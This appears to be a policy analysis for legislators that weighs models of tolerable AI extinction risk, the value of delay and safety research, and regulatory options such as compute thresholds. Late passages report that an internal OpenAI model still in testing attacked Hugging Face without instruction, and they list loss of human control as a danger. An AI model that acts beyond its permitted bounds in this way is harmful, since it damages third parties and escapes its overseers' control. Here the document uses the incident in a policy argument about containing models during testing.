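As people grow richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and a year of life matters more. Running the AI with a 1% annual risk of extinction therefore stops being worthwhile once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six. The timing depends on risk aversion (γ). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. When γ is 2 or 3, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing has a ceiling. With γ at 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is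 57% higher and the total risk has reached 4%.

### Jones's rule for a single gamble

Jones's fuller model treats AI as one gamble at the start. With probability δ everyone dies immediately. Otherwise people enjoy faster growth for ever, and perhaps longer lives. He assumes that without AI, consumption would grow by 2% a year and 1% of people would die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. The largest risk worth taking is

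δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with successful AI)

When γ is 2 and a year of life is worth six years of consumption, his formula for welfare becomes 7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g), where m is the yearly death rate, g is the growth rate and 0.01 is the discount rate. Without AI, the death rate is 1% and growth is 2%, so welfare is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325. If AI doubles growth to 4% and leaves the death rate unchanged, welfare is 7/0.02 − 1/0.06, or 333.3. The largest tolerable risk is then 1 − 325/333.3, or 2.5%.

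Jones did not publish results for 4% growth, but the same formula gives them. The other columns of the table are his.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 4% growth | 10% growth | Instant, infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 12% | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

### Why the answers differ so much

The ceiling on wellbeing explains most of the difference between the rows. When γ is 2, wellbeing in Jones's units is 7 − 1/c, with today's consumption set at 1. Americans are already at 6, and doubling their consumption would bring them to 6.5, but no amount of wealth could bring them above 7. Nobody should take a large risk of losing 6 to gain at most 1. When γ is 1, there is no ceiling, so enough money can justify almost any gamble. Jones finds this result unappealing and, like many economists,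 thinks γ above 1 is more realistic.

The last column is much higher because the ceiling does not apply to longer lives. A person who lives twice as long can have twice as many good years. Putting other numbers into the formula shows that growth hardly matters once AI halves the death rate. With γ at 2 and no extra growth, the tolerable risk would still be 26%. Even a one-tenth cut in the death rate, added to 10% growth, raises the tolerable risk from 4.9% to 9.7%. The argument for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on medicine. A legislator who hears that AI's benefits justify its dangers should ask which diseases it is expected to cure, and why a narrower, safer system could not cure them.

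The value of a year of life matters just as much. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses a similar model with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate. The tolerable risk of immediate extinction is 45% when risk aversion is 1, but only 0.28% when it is 1.5 and about 0.001% when it is 2. (The paper's text gives 0.0028% for the middle case, but its table gives 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) With risk aversion of 2, Jones would accept a 7.1% risk even for infinite consumption.

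The two results differ so much because Growiec and Prettner count wellbeing as zero when people consume the bare minimum, and the figures in their table fit a population that already consumes about 47,000 times that minimum. With risk aversion of 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption. If people valued life that highly, they would never drive to work. Jones's figure of 6 years of consumption is much more believable, but economists estimate such values largely from the extra pay that workers want for slightly more dangerous jobs, so it may be a poor guide to how people would feel about a 5% chance of extinction.

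Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the tolerable risk. In the case of infinite consumption with γ at 2, Jones lowered the discount rate by about one and a half percentage points. If AI did not lengthen lives, the tolerable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1%, because there was more future to lose. If AI halved the death rate, the tolerable risk rose from 30% to 91%. The model holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever, and it counts every additional person as a gain. The 91% is therefore less convincing to anyone who doubts that a bigger population is better in itself.

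Estimates of the risk vary as much as the cut-offs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a study of when rival countries would want to pause, reports that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. In surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, which could include a permanent loss of human control. The study uses 15% in its own calculations. If AI does not lengthen lives, 5%, 10% and 15% are all above Jones's cut-offs for γ of 2 or 3 and 10% growth, though 5% is only just above the 4.9% cut-off. If AI halves the death rate, all three are below the cut-offs.

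### What Jones leaves out

Jones's legislator can choose whether to build the AI but cannot make it safer first. He acknowledges that it may be best to wait while research lowers the risk and apply his rule only when the risk can't be reduced further. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he later estimated what that research would be worth. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per person. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk is justified, even if future generations are given no weight. In a March 2025 draft of the paper, he noted that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its national income during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

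Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same odds in both cases. Many people would disagree, because nine-tenths of humanity would survive the second disaster and could rebuild and have children. A legislator who thinks this matters should set the tolerable risk lower than Jones does.

His model has only two outcomes, but AI could also leave people alive and badly off. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even a selfish superintelligence would often have reasons not to destroy humanity. If people can move to a rival system's territory, each system has to treat them well enough to keep them. A single system with no rivals would still benefit from what people produce, much as a dictator benefits from taxpayers. Each of Thompson's cases makes extinction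 less likely but leaves people worse off than the one before. The argument depends on human work still having value to the machine, which is doubtful if machines do everything better and more cheaply.

Jones also leaves out catastrophes that AI might prevent. His formula can include them, because a yearly chance of extinction works like a higher death rate. Suppose that without AI humanity faces a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of dying out from war or disease, and that successful AI would remove it. With 10% growth and γ at 2, the tolerable risk from AI then rises from 4.9% to 9.6%. Other dangers are therefore a reason to accept more risk from AI, but not unlimited risk. This calculation also depends on AI removing those dangers, when AI-designed weapons could easily add to them.

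### Bostrom's argument that delay also kills

Bostrom did much to establish human extinction as an academic subject, so his paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) surprised many of his readers. He rejects the comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette and likens it instead to a heart patient's choice of a dangerous operation. The patient will soon die without surgery, and similarly, about 170,000 people already die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. Bostrom takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, considering only the interests of people alive today.

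In his first calculation, people alive now can expect to live about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, the death rate would be so low that life expectancy would reach about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Building it increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If people gained only 20 extra years, the threshold would be 33%.

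Discounting also matters a lot. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years, 10% growth and γ = 2, Jones's formula gives a tolerable risk of about 50%. Most of the gain in Bostrom's calculation comes centuries from now, and Jones's 1% discount rate makes those years count for little.

Bostrom then lets the legislator delay the launch while safety research reduces the risk by a constant proportion each year, though people go on dying in the meantime. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk by more than the chance that a person dies during the year and misses a launch that would have worked. The table gives the best waiting time from his formula when the risk starts at 50%.

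| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Best waiting time | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

Very slow safety research makes waiting pointless, and very fast research finishes the job soon. The longest delays come in between.

These waits are probably too short even for someone who accepts his moral view. Bostrom turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. The current death rate is only about 0.76% a year (170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year), because most people alive today are not old. With that rate and a 10% yearly cut in risk, launching would not be worthwhile until the risk had fallen to about 6%, instead of the 19% that follows from Bostrom's rate. The 6% threshold would rise as today's population aged, but most people could safely wait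 longer than his model implies.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is usually to get close to superintelligence quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it. He thinks researchers could learn most at that point, because they could study the real system instead of guessing about it. He also lists ways a pause could do harm. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, or push the work into military programmes and less cooperative countries. Chips and methods might keep improving during a pause, so that development jumped ahead when the pause ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He says his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

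### Future generations

The most common reply to Bostrom is that extinction would also prevent everyone who would have lived later. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die in any case, many of them horribly and too young. Extinction is different because nobody would live on after them. Bostrom's calculation ignores this difference. Bostrom notes that the risk of doom in his calculation could equally stand for the share of humanity that dies at launch, so a launch certain to kill 97% of people scores the same as one with a 97% chance of killing everybody.

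The reply greatly changes how much a delay must reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. Suppose a year's delay would cause all 62 million deaths that occur in that year. If only the 8.2 billion people alive today count, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least 0.76 percentage points. About 130 million babies are born each year, so another thousand years at that rate would add 130 billion people. If those future people count equally, a cut of less than 0.05 points is enough.

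*The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, an essay by an opponent of this reasoning, describes its conclusion as treating the lives lost to delay as negligible beside all future generations. That should worry a legislator whose constituents are among those who would die. Others think that people who never exist cannot lose anything, so preventing their births harms nobody. Philosophers take this position seriously, but few people hold it consistently. Governments already store nuclear waste in ways meant to protect people centuries from now. A legislature can give future generations some weight without letting them outweigh everyone alive, but it will have to decide how much.

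### Consent and unequal gains

Most of the people whom superintelligence might kill would have no say in the matter, unlike a heart patient deciding whether to have an operation. Haggstrom thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even he finds somewhat excessive. He would instead require consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept Bostrom's bargain. He guesses, without survey evidence, that most would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom could reply that people who die waiting for a cure have not consented to the delay. But stopping a company from risking other people's lives is different from taking that risk, and most legal systems treat the two differently.

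A legislature could not organize a worldwide vote, but it could refuse to treat a company's willingness to take a risk as the public's. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an interview published by SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, Jones worries that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. Growiec and Prettner similarly expect a few political leaders and chief executives, whose careers suggest unusually little fear of existential risk, to decide for everyone. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that selfish actors should accept riskier gambles than would be best for humanity, so sharing safety techniques with them may not always reduce the danger.

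The gains would also differ from person to person. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people risk the least from haste and would gain the most from a cure, while healthy young people would lose less by waiting. He adds that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore move faster. Jones's rule similarly implies that people in poorer countries should accept more risk. With γ at 2, a year of life in a country with half of America's consumption is worth only 2.5 years of consumption, so its people should accept an annual risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, compared with 1.7% for Americans.

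This argument assumes that poor people would get the growth and the medicine. Suppose only one person in ten received the treatment that extends life to 1,400 years, and the rest still had 40 years left. Average life expectancy would be 176 years, and Bostrom's calculation would justify a 77% risk of extinction. But nine people in ten would risk death and gain nothing. An average is a poor test of whether a risk is fair, so a committee should ask what each large group stands to gain and whether any law would ensure that group receives it.

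National legislatures represent only some of the people at risk. If the US Congress allowed a dangerous system, it would endanger Indians and Nigerians, who cannot vote in US elections. Banning a useful system might deny them a cure. Congress would be making either choice without their consent, which is a good reason to consult other governments.

### Testing the options against different assumptions

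No set of numbers in this debate is reliable enough to settle the question. A committee can still learn something by writing down its assumptions, changing them one at a time and looking for options that remain sensible throughout. The assumptions should include the risk from AI, the extra economic growth, the effect on death rates, the value of a year of life and whose welfare counts. Supporters and opponents of AI should both have a chance to challenge the range used for each one.

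In the models of Jones and Bostrom, neither building AI at once nor banning it permanently looks safe. At a 5% existential risk, building it is worthwhile if it halves the death rate, but not if it leaves the death rate unchanged, at least in Jones's model with risk aversion (γ) set to 2. A permanent ban would be a terrible mistake if AI would have doubled life expectancy at the same risk.

Whether a year's delay is worthwhile depends much less on the assumptions, provided developers spend the year on safety. The formulas also give the smallest fall in extinction risk that would justify such a delay. The figures below are upper limits, because postponing the benefits loses less when they may never come.

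| Assumptions | Largest risk worth taking if the alternative is never to build | Fall in risk that pays for a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, γ of 2, 10% growth | 4.9% | 0.2 points |
| Jones, γ of about 1, 10% growth | 35% | 0.7 points |
| Jones, γ of 2, 10% growth and half the death rate | 29% | 0.6 points |
| Jones, γ of 2, 10% growth and 1,400-year lives | 50% | 1.0 points |
| Bostrom, 1,400-year lives, no discounting | 97% | 2.4 points |

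The largest risk worth taking varies about twentyfold across the rows, but the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay is never above 2.4 percentage points. If the risk is 50% and a year of research would remove a tenth of it, the delay reduces the risk by 5 points, which is enough in every row. If the risk is 15%, the reduction is 1.5 points, which is enough in Jones's models but not in Bostrom's. If the risk is 5%, the reduction is half a point, which is enough only in the first row. These calculations leave out the ways a pause could go wrong, so the reduction needed is higher than they suggest. The case for spending on safety research without a delay is stronger, because it doesn't postpone AI's benefits and Jones found that spending at least 1% of national income was justified in most of his scenarios.

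Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies a similar test to a specific rule. Gan imagines a regulator who wants to cap the hazard rate, which is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month if it has not happened already. The regulator also wants development to finish no more than 12 months late, so that a rival country does not catch up. The rule must meet both limits at every level of safety-research productivity that the regulator cannot rule out. This test is cautious in the same way as maximin, but it considers only possibilities that someone can defend.

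In Gan's example, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. At his starting productivity, using all of a company's computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, or 17.2 months in total. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the deadline allows 30 months. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no policy could keep both promises. At a somewhat higher productivity, one policy that can keep them puts safety research first and then repeats the full-speed development path. It leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

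The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and a committee could reasonably use a much lower number. The range of possibilities is also a judgement. If a committee cannot rule out that safety research achieves nothing, no delay will pass the test, and the committee must again choose between the gamble and the ban. When an option passes or fails because of one number, the committee should ask its technical office to study that number first. In Gan's example, that number is how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

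## Deciding how early to act

Delaying an AI system can be worthwhile if researchers use the time to make it safer, or even just to find out how dangerous it is. Much of the dispute over when legislatures should act is about how much anyone would learn by waiting and what could go wrong in the meantime. Some people would rely on existing law until particular harms appear. Others would put off heavy rules but start building the government's ability to regulate. Still others want binding limits on developers now.

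### Acting on harms as they appear

Permissionless innovation is the idea that people should be able to build and sell new things without getting approval first. Its best-known advocate is Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he calls the "mother, may I" approach. According to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he would let experiments go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and would use targeted laws against specific abuses.

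A legislature that waits can see what has gone wrong and write a law for that problem, instead of guessing as Congress did with home taping. Early rules can also protect the companies that legislators want to restrain from competition. Thierer told the House Judiciary Committee in 2025 that paperwork favours those with the resources to handle it, and OpenAI can afford more lawyers than a start-up.

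Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposes early regulation even though he thinks superintelligence is 80% to 90% likely within 20 years. In September 2025 he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that an early rule can commit a country to a course that is hard to change. For example, he argues that if open-source AI lets many people build capable systems, no AI company may become powerful enough to dominate a country, and a badly designed law could destroy that protection. But Ball accepts that open models might be a terrible idea. Because nobody knows yet, he would take small steps and put off ambitious ones. He opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks, but supported the lighter SB 53 a year later, after reasoning models had impressed him.

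Path dependency also builds up where there is no law. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) cites a projection that AI investment will total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032 and treats this as a reason not to pause. But the Collingridge dilemma applies here too, because an industry that has spent that much will be much harder to restrict in 2032 than it is now.

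A strong recent argument for relying on existing law came from Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which was the victim of the July 2026 break-in. In September, he said that the legal system for cyberattacks already works well and that governments may only need to enforce it and adapt it to AI, according to Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need a New Regulatory Empire* (2026). His view deserves weight because the attack gave him a reason to want tougher rules, although licensing could hurt his company's platform for open models.

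However, the main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who break into computers intentionally. Leicht points out in *Locked Down* that OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face without instruction. A prosecutor might therefore find nobody who intended the attack. Victims can still sue for negligence, but a company can't pay more in compensation than it owns. Ball grants that markets, insurance and liability may not deal efficiently with a very unlikely catastrophe.

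David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, thinks AI companies can slow down without a law. He wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI make up the frontier of AI development, and that the threat of product-liability lawsuits already gives them a reason to be cautious. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), which reproduces his post, calls their request for federal rules a textbook case of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that suit it. The suspicion is reasonable, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not. Sacks tells the two companies to agree not to build superintelligence, but he also rejects any suspension of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

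Ball now seems to want more constraints. By October 2026 he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI. In a lecture at Harvard that month, he favoured clearer limits on AI systems, keeping some information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalizing the industry, according to *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical account in The Harvard Salient, a student publication. He still preferred agreements and incentives to direct regulation.

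### Building the capacity to regulate

Winter and Bullock propose a strategy called radical optionality, in which governments avoid heavy rules on AI for now but spend freely on their ability to regulate it well later. They would collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models, hire experts and help companies protect their models from theft.

They start by assuming a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years. They do not argue for this, but it is reasonable given the expert forecasts from spring 2026, which imply about a one-in-three chance by 2040. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) extends the period to about 15 years and says that even a small chance is enough.

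Winter and Bullock also assume deep uncertainty about what such systems will do and which rules would work, and conclude that detailed rules would probably miss the real problems. But uncertainty is just as much a reason to be careful about releasing the systems. To decide between caution about rules and caution about release, they rely on the observation that new technologies have usually brought net benefits in the long run, which they admit is a rough guide. It is an especially poor guide to the risk of extinction, because no one would have survived to observe a technology that caused it.

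Winter and Bullock's next premise is that a technology with great military uses will inevitably come under some government oversight. Hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons, and Winter and Bullock expect AI of similar military importance to be no different. Events soon supported them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026). They use "regulatory debt" to mean what builds up when a government handles new technologies with laws written for other purposes. Even opponents of regulation would benefit from a more competent government. R Street Institute's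 *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026) reports that Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute also complained about the June intervention.

The last premise, that governments need years to build this ability, matters most. If a government could set up a good testing agency in three months, it could safely wait until it needed one. Winter and Bullock object that AI companies can pay staff orders of magnitude more than governments can, and that government hiring is slow. Governments also tend to notice fast trends late. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, but growth continued at roughly 25% a year. Even Britain's AI Security Institute, which has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, depends on companies' goodwill after three years.

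Winter and Bullock would spend an "almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on these preparations. They argue that a measure is worth paying for even if it has only a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history. But this argument supports every programme with a small chance of helping, so a legislature cannot use it to choose which ones to fund. Most of their proposals are cheap, so Winter and Bullock hardly need the argument.

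Critics worry that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians can supervise the agencies, and that most of their measures give officials information rather than the power to forbid things. They leave wider emergency powers off their list because of the danger of abuse. As an example, they cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appears to have used powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish an American company for its position in a contract negotiation.

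Ball and others propose that private bodies do much of the regulating. Winter and Bullock see merit in this, but the government would still have to license those bodies, and only a government can compel a company that refuses to cooperate. Winter and Bullock also think that people who want stricter rules should support radical optionality in the meantime. This holds only if passing a light law does not make a stricter one less likely. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so after its first major AI law, it could well go years without passing another.

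### Restricting now

Proposals for binding limits range from tests that a model must pass before release to the Sanders-Casar bill of September 2026. According to the R Street Institute, the bill would pause AI development indefinitely, set prison sentences of up to 20 years for certain violations and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

The case for restriction is that some mistakes cannot be corrected, such as human extinction or the publication of a dangerous model's weights. Because of the pacing problem, a law may also come too late if Congress starts writing it only when the danger is obvious. In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei judged that governments' first moves were already at least a year behind the technology.

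Winter and Bullock accept the reasoning about catastrophes in theory, but they doubt that restrictions in democracies would make the world safer while authoritarian states continued their research. This objection is weaker if Sacks is right that Anthropic and OpenAI set the frontier, because a pause by them would slow the most advanced work until someone else caught up. But Sacks also thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement.

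*AI 2040*, the sequel to *AI 2027*, favors a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. *FP! Week In Review #41*, from the economics newsletter *Faster, Please!*, dismisses the scenario because it assumes that output would grow by 50% in 2032 alone. That assumption is a good reason to doubt the forecast, but it does not show that the delay would be a mistake.

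### What a year of waiting is worth

A pause makes more sense than a ban if people expect to learn something before it ends. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until people know more "option value". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a new system that would bring society a benefit of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 500 if it is dangerous, and that nobody can undo a launch. Waiting a year reveals whether it is safe. If it is, the company launches it a year late, and society loses 10 from the delay. If it is dangerous, the company never launches it.

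With a 10% chance of danger, launching now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500, or 40, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 90, or 81. With a 1% chance of danger, launching now is worth 94 and waiting is worth about 89, so the information is not worth the delay. The two choices are equally good when the chance of danger is 10/510, or about 2%.

Tests rarely find every danger. If a year of testing finds only half of them, a system with a 10% chance of being dangerous still has a 5% chance of being both dangerous and launched. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 90 − 0.05 × 500, or 56, and the break-even risk rises to about 4%.

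| Chance of danger | Launch now | Wait a year and learn everything | Wait a year and find half of the dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94 | 89 | 87 |
| 2% | 88 | 88 | 83 |
| 5% | 70 | 86 | 73 |
| 10% | 40 | 81 | 56 |
| 20% | −20 | 72 | 22 |

Imperfect tests can justify a longer wait. Suppose a second year would cost another 10 and find half of the remaining dangers. At a 10% risk, waiting two years is worth 59.5, slightly more than waiting one, but a third year lowers the value to about 57. At a 20% risk, a legislator who could only allow or ban the launch would ban it, which is worth 0, while waiting a year is worth 22 even with the weaker tests. But if a year revealed less than a tenth of the dangers, waiting would never be the best choice, and it would be better to launch if the risk was below about 17% and ban the system if it was higher. Anyone proposing a pause should therefore say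 what people would learn from it.

Ball makes a similar argument about laws, because he thinks an early law is the step that is hard to undo. A legislature keeps more choices open by delaying whichever step is harder to reverse. Congress can repeal a law or give it an end date, while nobody can recall published weights, so this reasoning usually favours testing a model before its release over waiting to legislate. But laws are harder to undo than they look, and even a temporary one can last for decades, as the 1957 nuclear liability cap has.

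### Three models of how people learn about a technology

In the example, information arrives because a year passes. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make the same assumption about a whole economy. Each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be harmful, and if it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to appear. Each year without one lowers that chance, which falls to about 8% after 20 such years.

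The best policy under these assumptions is gradual adoption. Sectors where misuse would do the least damage switch first, and the rest follow as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. A faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it does more damage when misused. Its benefits also grow so quickly that delaying adoption by a few years sacrifices little by comparison.

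Without regulation, companies would adopt AI too fast because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order, because a use like AI-generated disinformation could be a disaster for democracy but profitable for a social media company. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-risk sectors adopt AI freely while making the riskiest sectors wait until a set date.

The long delays depend heavily on how long a disaster would take to appear. If it typically took two years instead of 20, the same formula would give full adoption after 12 or 13 years. The model also starts the new technology at the same quality as the old one, so early adopters gain very little. Legislators should take the gradual order of adoption from this model, but not the dates.

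Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, starts from the opposite assumption, that people discover harms only by using the technology. His model has two periods. The more widely people use AI in the first, the more likely they are to notice any harm before the second. If they can stop using it, full adoption at once is best as long as the chance of harm is below

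(1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

Here b is the benefit from one period's use, d is the damage if the technology is harmful, and δ is the weight given to the second period. (Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the expected values in his proof give a plus.) If the benefit is 100 and the damage is 600, a harmful system causes a net loss of 500, as in the invented example. With δ at 0.9, immediate use is worthwhile if the chance of harm is no more than 27.5%. Without any opportunity to learn, the limit would be about 17%.

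If people cannot stop using the technology, the amount of early use to allow depends on how likely harm seems at the start. At a 15% chance of harm, a legislator who expected to learn nothing would allow full use. With the same figures, Gans's model gives about 57% of full use in the first period, to limit the damage if the technology turns out to be harmful. At 18%, the same legislator would allow no use, but the model gives about 45%, because limited use may show that the technology is safe. Gans compares these results with learning in a laboratory, which requires no public use.

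| | People learn by using the technology | People learn in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| They can stop using it | Adopt faster | No change |
| They cannot stop using it | Optimists slow down, pessimists speed up | Optimists slow down, pessimists do not change |

Both kinds of learning matter for AI. Laboratory tests can show whether a model finds flaws in software, but they cannot easily show how a chatbot will affect students over several years. Gans thinks laboratory tests are weakest where harm depends on how people respond to the technology.

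*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two. In its model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up its technology, by developing it further or deploying it more widely, and cannot scale back down. The company learns from scaling and from the passage of time, and it knows at least as much as the regulator. It agrees with society about which outcomes are good and bad, but it cares too little about the harm or gains too much from success.

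The regulator should first work out how fast she would scale the technology herself, using only what she knows, then cap the company at that pace and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. The company may always go slower. Because it underestimates harm, any news bad enough to make it slow down would also worry the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better guarantee in the worst case, however the company learns. With a finite number of technology levels, it is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later without having committed to it in advance.

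The proof covers a single company and requires a regulator that can measure the scale and enforce the limit. A company racing a rival might go up to the limit even if its own researchers were frightened. Society would then do only as well as the regulator's information allowed when setting the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limit should be or who should set it.

### Whether the events of 2026 call for binding rules

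Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough, and that real regulation could become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and serious risks to public safety are appearing. Two months after their essay, Amodei argued that the risks had arrived. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software. Anthropic had supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures, partly because nobody knew enough to write more precise ones, but he now called such measures "not enough".

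Amodei wants the most powerful AI models regulated like aircraft. An outside body would test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release. He does not propose a halt. He thinks harsher rules may become necessary, "perhaps relatively soon", but that it is too early to design them. He once made the same argument for patience about the rules he now supports.

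Amodei's case is strongest on cyberattacks. Testers can directly measure a model's ability to carry them out, and the danger is concrete, so even Thierer's rule, which makes an exception for concrete and near-term threats, might allow action. Waiting another year would reveal little about whether the danger exists. On biological weapons, Amodei says only that he believes the risks may soon follow. But a mistake could be irreversible, so mandatory tests make sense even while the risk is uncertain. The evidence does not yet support an indefinite pause on all advanced AI, because experts' median forecast for AGI is still 2050 and nobody has set out what would end the pause.

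The break-in at Hugging Face, a month after Amodei's essay, strengthened the case for binding rules but exposed a gap in his proposal. The attack came from an internal OpenAI model that was still in testing, so a government with power only over releases could not have prevented it. The economists' account of laboratory learning also assumes that tests do no harm. A law would need to cover how companies contain models during tests as well as whether they may release them. The break-in also weakens Koh and Sanguanmoo's judgement of 2 June that the 2023 call for a pause looked premature because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm.

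By September Amodei was urging companies to slow down, which went further than what he had asked of governments in June. If Congress had written his June proposal into law without a way to update it, the law would have lagged behind his own position within three months. This is a practical reason to set a limit that can change with the evidence. But changing it sensibly requires officials who can judge that evidence, and the June suspension of Anthropic's models showed how improvised the government's methods still were. Building capacity and writing binding rules therefore have to overlap, and licensed private testers could do some of the testing while the government hires its own.

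Any bill also has to survive a presidential veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, a Cato Institute article, sees this as a chance to pass light rules that address the main concerns. Reporting requirements and funding for testing would fit that description better than a power to block releases. But the Trump administration has already forced a company to withdraw its newest models, so it may object less to such a power than to Congress setting the terms.

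## Defining who is covered and keeping the law up to date

Any rule for AI developers has to define which companies or models it covers. A definition that is too broad can require a student who adapts a small model to file the same reports as OpenAI, while one that is too narrow can leave out a dangerous model. AI also changes so fast that a good definition can be out of date before the next election, so legislators need to decide at the start who may change it and how.

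### What a law can measure

A compute threshold is a cut-off in the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A developer can calculate the figure before training starts, from the number of chips and the time they will run, and an inspector can check it against invoices and electricity bills. A law can therefore apply before the model exists. In the early 2020s training compute was also a fair guide to ability, because bigger training runs usually produced better models. It is a worse guide now because developers can increase ability without adding much to the count. They can let a finished model reason for longer, connect it to better tools, or train a small model on a large one's answers.

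The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte drafted in July, uses the same threshold as SB 53 and counts later rounds of training as well as the first. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also use 10²⁶ in their bill. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes this threshold as deliberately high, so that it catches only frontier models.

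A cut-off based on training cost is easier for voters to picture, and it spares small companies. But training cost depends on the price of chips, and a developer that owns its chips has some freedom in how it calculates the cost of using them.

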